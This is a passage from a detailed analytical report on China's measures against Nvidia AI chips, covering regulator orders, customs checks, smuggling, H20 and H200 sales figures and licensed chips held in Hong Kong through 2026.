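On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. According to *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US Chinas larger agendas*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards and had started testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after hearing from the CAC. The Financial Times, which had three sources, described the order as stronger than the earlier guidance on the H20.

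The newspaper first reported that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips. It then removed the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected its summary of the report, published by Bloomberg Law as *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), to match. About eight hours later, Bloomberg published an account from its own sources, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), which opens by naming the RTX Pro 6000D as the chip that companies had to stop ordering.

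The wider version of the CAC's September instruction reappeared in October, when the Financial Times wrote in *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* that the instruction had covered "all Nvidia products". The article is about border inspections and mentions the instruction only as background. It gives no source for this description and does not explain why the scope had changed since the September correction. Reuters could not immediately verify the October story, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips*.

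The accounts differ on whether companies could still buy the H20. In the narrow account, officials had only discouraged buying it, while in the wide one the CAC had now banned it too, so ByteDance and Alibaba could no longer order either of Nvidia's main AI chips for China.

Later events fit the narrow account somewhat better. Global Trade Alert, which catalogues trade restrictions, lists separate reports of Chinese measures against the H200 in January 2026 and against a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, that May. An order against every Nvidia product would have made these measures at least partly redundant for the companies that received it. This evidence isn't decisive, because the US government did not yet allow H200 sales in September 2025, and an import rule reaches far more buyers than an order to a few companies. The CAC may also have given different companies different instructions,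 or vague ones.

The order against the RTX Pro 6000D is well supported. The Financial Times and Bloomberg each had their own sources for it, although some of these could be the same people. Much less is known about its form, the full list of companies it covered and how long it was meant to last. Global Trade Alert's entry on the order, *China*, lists the type of instrument as "unclear" and gives no end date.

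#### Demand before the order

A day before the news of the order, *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* (Mo and Goh, Reuters) reported that demand for the card was already lukewarm and that some large firms had decided not to buy it. Two sources with knowledge of the procurement talks said buyers found the card expensive for what it did. It cost around 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and in tests of samples it was slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that grey-market dealers in China offered for less than half the price despite a US ban on its sale there.

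The H20 was also better value for inference. At Mo and Goh's prices of $10,000 to $12,000, it provided 330 to 400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for every $1,000, compared with about 200 for the RTX Pro 6000D. Buyers also hoped that Washington would approve the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with up to six times the H20's performance at about twice its price.

This is consistent with the Financial Times' report that several companies planned to buy tens of thousands, since others could have been staying away. But those plans look modest next to JPMorgan's forecast that Nvidia would produce 1.5 million of the cards in the second half of 2025. Even 100,000 would have been less than 7% of that. Companies that had already decided against the card had to change very little to obey the CAC. Official pressure over the H20, which was already public when they decided, may also have contributed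 to their reluctance.

#### How Nvidia and Beijing responded

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in London during President Trump's state visit to Britain when the news broke. He told reporters that Nvidia could only be "in service of a market if a country wants us to be". He said he was disappointed but patient because the two governments had "larger agendas to work out". PC Gamer's *'I'm disappointed with what I see' says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that he expected to discuss the matter with Trump. Huang did not dispute the report of the order, which mildly supports it, but he did not say that Nvidia had heard about the order from the CAC or from its customers.

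The CAC, Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters. Some analysts were cautious. In Vishnoi and Chan's *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says*, Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée discusses what a complete ban would show "if true".

On 18 September a reporter from the news agency AFP asked Lin Jian to confirm the story. This time Lin did not claim to be unfamiliar with it, but he neither confirmed nor denied the order. The Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2025*, records that he referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" and added that China opposed discriminatory measures against particular countries in trade and technology. Unpublished guidance can be useful to a government in such exchanges, since Lin could criticise trade discrimination without having to defend a Chinese rule that singled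 out an American company.

### Data centres with state money

The guidance that Reuters reported on 5 November was the broadest so far. It required new data centres that had received any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), the story as carried by Free Malaysia Today. Owners of projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more. The authorities would decide case by case on projects further along.

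PC Gamer mentions an earlier report that China had told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from domestic makers. The November guidance would raise that share to 100% for the projects it covers. It would also affect AMD and Intel, which sell data-centre chips in China.

A longer copy of the Reuters story, LexisNexis' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, says the guidance covers the H20 and the more powerful H200 and B200. Washington did not allow Nvidia to sell the latter two to China at the time, but buyers could get them from grey-market dealers. A rule on what a data centre may contain covers these chips too, unlike an order to cancel purchases from Nvidia, and inspectors can check compliance on site.

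State funding also extends the rule to private companies. By Reuters' count, AI data-centre projects in China have drawn more than $100 billion in state money since 2021, and most data centres in the country have received some. In the same story, Reuters reports that Micron decided to leave China's server chip market two years after its chips were banned from critical infrastructure, so a partial ban can eventually drive a supplier out of the whole market.

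The evidence for this guidance is weaker than for the September order. Reuters had two sources, who did not identify the agency behind the guidance and did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. The CAC and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters' questions. One source described a case in which a private company planned to use Nvidia chips in a data centre in a northwestern province, developed with some state funding, but suspended the project before construction began.

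## Customs inspections and the fall in Nvidia's China sales

Window guidance binds only the companies that receive it, and some companies had ignored the milder advice of 2024. From about September 2025, Chinese customs officers also looked for Nvidia's chips at the border. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million between late July and late October. The inspections had little to do with this drop, because Washington had stopped the sales in April and they had barely restarted when the inspections began.

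### The inspections at the ports

The Financial Times reported on 10 October 2025, citing three people with knowledge of the operation, that customs officers had begun strict checks on semiconductor shipments at major Chinese ports over the previous few weeks. The officers coordinated with the CAC and first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure that companies had stopped ordering them. One of the people said that officers had since extended the checks to all advanced semiconductor products. Two said that some officials were also searching companies' past import declarations for false statements about such products.

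Customs did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters' summary of the story described the wider checks as covering advanced products that breach US export limits. The newspaper's wording was broader and would include chips that an American company had exported with a licence. Neither account gives the number of shipments stopped or chips seized.

Customs authorities were also investigating whether Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency trading firm from New York, had installed customised processors and networking hardware at the Shanghai Futures Exchange that did not match its customs declaration, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*. The Financial Times counted the inquiry as part of the new wave of import controls. The case has limited relevance to the H20 because Tower's alleged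 offence concerned trading equipment, but it showed other importers that officials might reopen paperwork for goods already in the country.

Customs had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duty. The H20 was also hard to block because no published Chinese rule banned it, so an officer who found a correctly declared shipment had only unpublished guidance to go on. A false declaration is an ordinary customs offence, which may be why officials reviewed past declarations. Even without an offence, officers could delay a shipment by asking questions, and the delay would matter to a company waiting for chips to fill a data centre.

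### Chips that Washington had already banned

The wider checks also affected chips that the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell in China. In July 2025 the Financial Times had estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China illegally in the three months after Washington tightened export controls in April. The newspaper based this estimate on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew the deals directly, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The most sought-after chip was the B200, which is from a newer generation than the H20 and much more powerful. Chinese distributors had started selling it in May to suppliers of data centres for Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily.

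The estimate is rough because it is based on contracts, which don't prove that the goods arrived. Reuters could not verify it. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient. That may be true, but buyers apparently still wanted the chips. If the estimate is right, they spent about twenty times as much on smuggled chips in those three months as Nvidia earned from the H20 in the following quarter.

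"Smuggling" can refer to two different offences here. US law prohibits sending a B200 to China without a licence, even if the Chinese customs paperwork is correct. Chinese customs law prohibits hiding or misdescribing goods or evading duty, whether or not the US has licensed the export. A B200 shipped from Malaysia to Shenzhen could therefore violate US law and still be a legal import in China. Chinese customs is the one checkpoint that every physical shipment into China has to pass, but as long as its officials cared only about duty, they did not help Washington enforce its export controls.

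By checking all advanced chips, customs officers were in effect helping to enforce American export controls. Their own reason for doing so was that a company officials had talked out of buying H20s might otherwise have turned to smuggled B200s, which compete even more strongly with Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware expected the checks to hurt the grey market and the repair trade as well (*China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*). Buyers had been relying on reused A100 and H100 boards, and underground workshops were servicing hundreds of accelerators a month.

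The evidence for this part of the operation is thin, since only one of the Financial Times' sources described it. Whatever the officers did, they did not end the smuggling:

- C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were likely still reaching Chinese users. One was direct acquisition by universities and research institutes, which it studied for the period from July 2025 to January 2026.
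- In March 2026 US prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, as Fortune (2026) reported. He has pleaded not guilty.

Nvidia was slow to acknowledge that its chips were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop it alone and that industry and the US government had to work together.

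### The restriction on a gaming card

In May 2026 Chinese customs reportedly went further and banned a specific Nvidia product, the RTX 5090D V2. The card is a weakened version of Nvidia's top gaming card, made for China to comply with US rules and on sale there since August 2025. According to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 19 May that China had added the card to a customs ban list on 15 May. Huang was in Beijing that day, accompanying President Trump on his state visit.

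Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* cites a similar report from the hardware site HKEPC that customs told Chinese board makers it would not clear the card. Wccftech treats this as a market rumour, but it fits the Financial Times' report, and such a ban could plausibly become known through a notice to manufacturers. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) lists the measure as in force, with no end date.

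The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* explains that Chinese AI buyers had been using the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card, as a workaround while they could not get the H200. Some had already preferred a gaming card to the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025. Asia Times noted that the ban also affected people with no connection to the large technology companies, including gamers and hobbyist AI developers.

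The method had also changed. In October 2025, customs officers were checking whether companies had followed advice not to buy the chips, and a company with a good enough reason could still hope to import one. A product on a ban list, by contrast, cannot be imported, regardless of who orders it.

### H20 sales by quarter

Nvidia's fiscal year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar year, so its fiscal 2026 ended in January 2026, but the table below uses calendar dates. The figures come from Nvidia's quarterly results, its earnings calls and its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, which lists the H20 charges for three quarters.

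| Quarter ended | H20 sales | H20 inventory charges |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, all before the US rule of 9 April | $4.5 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | None to China; about $650 million elsewhere | $180 million released |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | Insignificant |
| 25 January 2026 | Not known; Nvidia's forecast assumed no data-centre chip revenue from China | Not known |
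| 26 April 2026 | Not known | None |
| 26 July 2026 | Not known; Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter again assumed none | Insignificant |

At the $10,000 to $12,000 per chip that Reuters reported in September, $50 million would buy 4,000 to 5,000 chips, and the $4.6 billion would buy roughly 400,000. Nvidia gave the $50 million as a total for the H20 and did not say how much came from China.

The $4.5 billion charge covered chips in stock and components that Nvidia had promised to buy for orders it received before 9 April. In the call transcribed in AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said that the US rule gave it no grace period to sell them and that the chip had no market outside China. But in the next quarter it sold about $650 million worth of the chips to a customer outside China, according to Asianet Newsable, and reversed $180 million of the charge because it had sold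 stock it had already written off.

Nvidia's charges are a poor measure of the Chinese campaign's effect, because the company took the largest one more than three months before the CAC's summons. When large Chinese orders then failed to arrive, Nvidia had already written off much of the stock it might have used to fill them, so it had little left to write down.

Nvidia reportedly halted H20 production in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia only told some suppliers to pause H20-related work "amid changing rules" and was exploring a successor. The US and China were both changing their rules at the time. The pause probably didn't cause the low sales that quarter, because at the end of August Nvidia still thought it could ship billions of dollars' worth of H20s.

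Nvidia's forecasts have left out data-centre chip revenue from China ever since. Nvidia (2026) repeated the exclusion in August 2026, and Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the company's November forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter also excludes China. These forecasts don't prove that sales were zero, because a company can leave out uncertain sales and still make some. The exclusion also doesn't cover gaming cards, so the restriction on the RTX 5090D V2 affected sales that Nvidia may still have been expecting.

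The loss has become easier for Nvidia to bear as its revenue has grown. Another $4.6 billion would have equaled only 4% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026, compared with about a tenth of its revenue in early 2025.

#### Huang on market share

Huang has usually described the loss as a share of the Chinese market. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that October he said it had gone from 95% to zero. He was criticising American export policy both times, and the 95% figure dates from before the first controls in 2022. By his figures, almost half of the loss came before the Chinese campaign began.

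"Zero" is close to the truth for new data-centre chips, given sales of $50 million. It excludes the chips already running in Chinese data centres, which developers there still mostly relied on, and smuggled chips. *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) reports that Nvidia's management estimated the market at $50 billion in May 2025. That was the amount Nvidia thought it could compete for, and H20 sales had never come near it.

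### How much each cause can explain

H20 sales to China fell from $4.6 billion to nothing in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, four days before the CAC summoned Nvidia. The American licence rule explains this part of the fall. Fortune (2025) reported that the rule had already kept Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion worth of H20s in the previous quarter, and that Nvidia expected it to cost $8 billion more in the July quarter. Chinese officials had been quietly discouraging H20 purchases since 2024, but companies had still ordered heavily.

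The campaign can therefore explain only why sales did not recover. They might not have fully recovered even in a free market, because some of the early orders came from companies stocking up before an expected American ban.

According to AlphaStreet's transcript, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on 27 August 2025 that the company should be able to ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter from late July to late October if "geopolitical issues" eased, and more if it received more orders. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, between 1% and 2.5% of that. There are four main possible explanations for the shortfall.

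Nvidia could ship only to customers with a US licence, and by late August only a few had one. But Kress knew this when she gave her range for sales, and she said more orders would mean more sales. This suggests that licences already granted, or those she expected soon, would have covered at least the lower end of that range.

Washington's 15% share of $2 billion to $5 billion in sales would have been $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia was to pay this out of its own revenue, so the payment gave Chinese buyers no reason to stay away unless Nvidia raised its prices. Uncertainty about the arrangement was a bigger obstacle. According to Fortune (2025), Kress said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Partly for this reason, Nvidia had still shipped nothing under its licences by mid-September, seven weeks into a thirteen-week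 quarter.

If that problem had gone away in mid-September, Nvidia would have had about six weeks left in the quarter. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in roughly ten weeks before the April rule, and at the same pace could have sold about $2.7 billion in six. A delay of that length might therefore explain around half of a lost quarter's sales, but it can't explain why sales were only $50 million unless it went on much longer. It is not known whether or when Washington and Nvidia settled the matter.

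Some buyers were holding out for the stronger B30A, which they hoped Washington would approve. Others could already get B200s on the black market. Companies with H20s from the spring could wait a few months, and some probably did. Nobody has estimated how much these choices affected sales. But large firms were still hoping in early September that Nvidia would process their H20 orders, which suggests they were not holding out for a better chip.

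In November Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive Chinese market (Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)). This is the best evidence that the campaign worked. If American paperwork had been the only problem, Nvidia should have had large orders that it couldn't fill. Instead it described a lack of large orders, which is the effect that letters telling companies to avoid the chip would have.

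Her explanation still leaves room for doubt. "Geopolitical issues" could refer to either government, and Nvidia had good reason to be vague because it needed the goodwill of both. It also had reason to mention competition, since it wanted permission to sell China stronger chips. The large firms' hopes in early September suggest that some demand existed, although a buyer can tell a supplier what it wants and hold back the formal order until officials approve.

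On this evidence, Chinese pressure was probably the largest single reason for the missing sales in that quarter, and it could account for nearly all of them. Kress's estimate of $2 billion to $5 billion is not a firm upper limit, because she gave it four weeks after the summons and may already have left some customers out. But a buyer who had received a letter from the authorities, had no licence yet and was hoping for a B30A had three reasons not to order, and Nvidia's accounts don't separate their effects.

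The customs inspections can explain very little of the fall in sales. They started late in the quarter, and customs officers can stop only chips that someone has ordered and Nvidia has shipped. The inspections may have mattered more as a deterrent, because companies that ignored the guidance now risked having their chips held at the border. Nvidia has not published a separate sales figure for the RTX Pro 6000D, so nobody outside the company can say how much the September order against that card cost Nvidia.

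The causes are even harder to separate after October 2025. In December the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which gave Chinese companies an obvious commercial reason not to buy the H20, whatever their government advised.

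## Case-by-case import approval for the H200 in 2026

The H200 was much harder for China to refuse than the H20. It has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and more and faster memory, which makes it useful for training large models as well as running them. After Washington cleared it in December 2025, Chinese officials began deciding which companies could have the chips, how many each could have, and what they could use them for.

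### What each government asks for

Getting a US export licence for an H200 doesn't guarantee Chinese import approval, or the other way round.

The American terms are public. On 13 January 2026 BIS announced that it would review applications for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then it had in effect presumed that it would refuse them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes what an applicant has to show:

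- The exports will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent party in the United States has tested the product's performance and security.

Washington also takes a share of the money. Trump wrote in a social media post, quoted by ArcaMax, that 25% would "be paid to the United States of America". The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chips would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. Under the arrangement, they go there first and incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At least on paper, an import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes that made the 15% payment on the H20 legally doubtful. But testing the chips in the United States is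 unlikely to have reassured the CAC, which had demanded only months earlier that Nvidia explain possible backdoors.

China has published no comparable rule, so its terms are known only through unnamed sources. The NDRC must approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relays a Financial Times story. Companies must also explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs. Officials asked H20 buyers much the same question in letters in August 2025, but now a company that gives a good answer could receive a limited number of chips.

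Officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference, according to a July report in *The Information* summarised in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This makes the shift from the H20 to the H200 look less like a reversal. The H20 is mainly good for inference, so it competed with domestic chips for the work officials wanted them to do. A limited number of H200s used for training would compete with them less.

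A shipment can stop at several points:

1. BIS can refuse the licence or approve fewer chips than the applicant asked for.
2. Testing and customs formalities in the United States can delay the chips.
3. The NDRC can refuse the purchase, reduce it or steer the buyer towards using the chips outside the mainland.
4. Chinese customs can hold the chips at the mainland border.
5. Nvidia can decide not to ship, even with both permissions.

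### Licences without deliveries

China reportedly restricted the H200 in January, soon after Washington cleared it. Feng (2026) writes in *Game-changer?* that Beijing deliberately kept Chinese firms from buying the chip in early 2026.

Meanwhile, by May BIS had cleared around 10 Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In July a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other firms also got approval to buy advanced Nvidia or AMD chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

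Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips under the licences. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that he meant deliveries to both mainland China and Hong Kong. Any approvals Beijing may have given in the spring had led to almost no deliveries by then.

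Beijing was already changing course by 8 July, when *The Information* reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The next day Feng reported a similar plan, citing a separate source who named Alibaba. Analysts described the plan as a compromise to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, thought China might allow the imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

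In August, the Financial Times reported, citing two sources, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks. These were the first sizeable deliveries. Tencent had not been among the three companies named in July, so either the plan had grown or the first reports were incomplete. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each by early November.

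The timing suggests Chinese approval was the main obstacle. American licences had existed for months, but deliveries picked up only after the reported change in Beijing. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, also blamed limited sales on Beijing's refusal to authorise imports, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). American testing and the time needed to organise production may have added to the delay, but they don't explain why buyers with licences for tens of thousands of chips received about 10,000.

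Demand greatly exceeded these deliveries. By the end of October a mainland dealer was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies without official approval could still find H200s at a high price because, according to three of Reuters' sources, small quantities also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### How many chips Washington approved

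The best figures for American approvals come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Both figures include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down part of the total:

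| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD (carmaker) | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (video app) | none listed | 75,000 |
| **Total for these buyers** | **272,000** | **300,000** |

ByteDance's and Tencent's AMD chips were for subsidiaries. The table accounts for 572,000 of the 879,868 chips, leaving about 308,000 for other buyers. DeepSeek isn't listed, although Chinese officials had reportedly told the company it could buy H200s. Some of the remaining chips may have been for DeepSeek, or the company may have had Beijing's support but no American licence.

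ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian-language report, cites Bloomberg for a much lower total of 272,000 chips approved as of May. This is probably a subtotal for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the list, and their chips add up to 272,000. That is 31% of the full total, which is consistent with former US official Chris McGuire's remark that listed companies accounted for over 30% of the chips.

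The Nvidia column in the table also adds up to 272,000, by coincidence. It includes ByteDance's 75,000 Nvidia chips and leaves out the 75,000 AMD chips for Tencent's subsidiary. This total may undercount the H200s that Washington had approved, because it omits any Nvidia chips among the remaining 308,000.

BIS approved about 26% of the chips that companies requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything, but the percentage is weak evidence of how well they checked the buyers. According to the committee, every application listed the risk of diversion as low. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smugglers. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. Nvidia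 replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

These records also can't show how many chips arrived. The tables, dated 11 May, list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped" and predate the August deliveries and any later changes to the licences.

### Do the sales match the deliveries?

On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. The total was up from $50 million a year earlier and was a little over half of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025.

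If the only deliveries had been the 20,000 chips reported in August, Nvidia would have earned $120,000 on each, which is too much. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports that an October tender at a Chinese university listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $65,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 37,000 chips. Nvidia probably charges large customers less than a university pays for two cards in a tight market, so the real number could be much higher.

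The dealer's price from a year earlier gives another rough check. It was a third of 6 million yuan, or 2 million yuan for an eight-chip server. That is 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) per chip, including a share of the cost of the rest of the server. At that price, the sales would come to about 65,000 chips.

Reuters' report of about 10,000 chips for each of "several" companies roughly fits this range, since four to six companies would have received 40,000 to 60,000. The match is loose, partly because only one person gave Reuters the figure, and partly because Nvidia's total may include H20s, which are also licensed Hopper products, or H200s that Chinese companies bought and kept in Hong Kong. But the revenue doesn't point to large numbers of deliveries that reporters missed. Nvidia is also unlikely to have sold 200,000 H200s that quarter, because it would have received only $12,000 for each,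 about what an H20 cost in 2025.

Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, or $11 billion. Licensed Hopper chips made up little more than a fifth of that. The rest could include gaming cards, weaker professional cards and equipment that Chinese companies use abroad.

In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US export limits, at a combined sticker price of more than $35 billion. Orders of this size are hard to reconcile with Beijing now rejecting every weak Nvidia chip and admitting only a few strong ones. But the companies may still have to cancel them, as ByteDance and Alibaba had to do with much smaller orders for the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025.

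### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. That was at least ten times the number that several companies had reportedly received by then.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, plus those already on the mainland, would also slightly exceed everything BIS could have approved for Nvidia by 11 May. At least 300,000 of the 879,868 approved chips were AMD's, so at most about 580,000 could have been Nvidia's. The chips in Hong Kong count towards that limit because the United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to send them there.

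Later licences could explain the difference. BIS approved more buyers in July (also reported in Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the Financial Times put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, compared with 75,000 Nvidia chips in the May records. A few companies with larger allowances would be enough to make the totals match. The estimate of 600,000 could also be too high, or it could include chips without a valid licence for a Chinese buyer.

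Kessler said in mid-July that very few chips had reached Hong Kong or the mainland. If he was right, nearly all of the stock arrived in the following sixteen weeks. In August Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. It could have moved these to Hong Kong while it waited for orders to clear, but no published shipping records confirm this.

Nvidia can't have sold most of the stock to Chinese customers during the quarter, because selling all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would have brought in only $4,000 each. Most of the chips probably still belonged to Nvidia or to companies that build servers for it, so those companies would probably bear most of any loss if Beijing never lets the chips in. The H200 has buyers in other countries, although sending the chips there may require another American permission.

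#### Whose rule keeps them there

Beijing's rule keeps the chips off the mainland. US export controls do not distinguish between Hong Kong and the mainland, but Hong Kong is a separate customs territory. A licensed H200 can therefore be held legally in Hong Kong and still need Chinese approval to enter the mainland. The terms of an individual US licence could also limit where a buyer may use the chips, but Reuters' sources pointed to China's refusal to approve large imports.

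The reports differ on whether the chips are in Hong Kong temporarily or are meant to stay there. Reuters described chips awaiting shipment to the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported in August that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their US chip allowance off the mainland, and that regulators were directing companies towards Hong Kong. A company could then own the chips and use them over a network from Shenzhen or Beijing.

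Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run so many H200s, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them could need 420 megawatts before counting cooling and the rest of each server. If a buyer could use the chips only in Hong Kong, most of their computing power would go unused, so that approval would be worth much less than approval to bring them into mainland China.

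### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia announced the $2.4 billion in sales and the end of the shipments on the same earnings call. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China".

AsiaOne reports that Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Two days later an Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, repeated that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but this is too general to explain the halt.

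The halt does not show that either government had withdrawn its permission. Kress's statement applies only to Nvidia's licensed Hopper products, not to AMD's chips or the weaker Nvidia cards that need no licence. It also leaves unclear what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia still owns them, Chinese import approval would no longer be enough to get them across the border, because Nvidia would also have to resume shipping. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Nvidia does not appear to have announced a resumption by early December.

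## Could Chinese chips take the place of Nvidia's?

The order against the RTX Pro 6000D rested on regulators' conclusion that Chinese processors now matched or beat the Nvidia chips Washington allowed into China. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulators reached this conclusion after summoning Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their chips compared with Nvidia's. In October the newspaper attributed much the same view to senior officials in Beijing. That view was right about the RTX Pro 6000D but only partly right about the H20, and Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace the H20s that Chinese companies had been buying.

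The four companies the regulators asked all design AI chips and stood to gain if officials turned buyers away from Nvidia, although Alibaba and Baidu also buy Nvidia's chips and knew what they would lose. No test results are public. US export rules also limited the H20 to 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a Chinese chip could exceed that and still be far behind the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere.

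### The chips on paper

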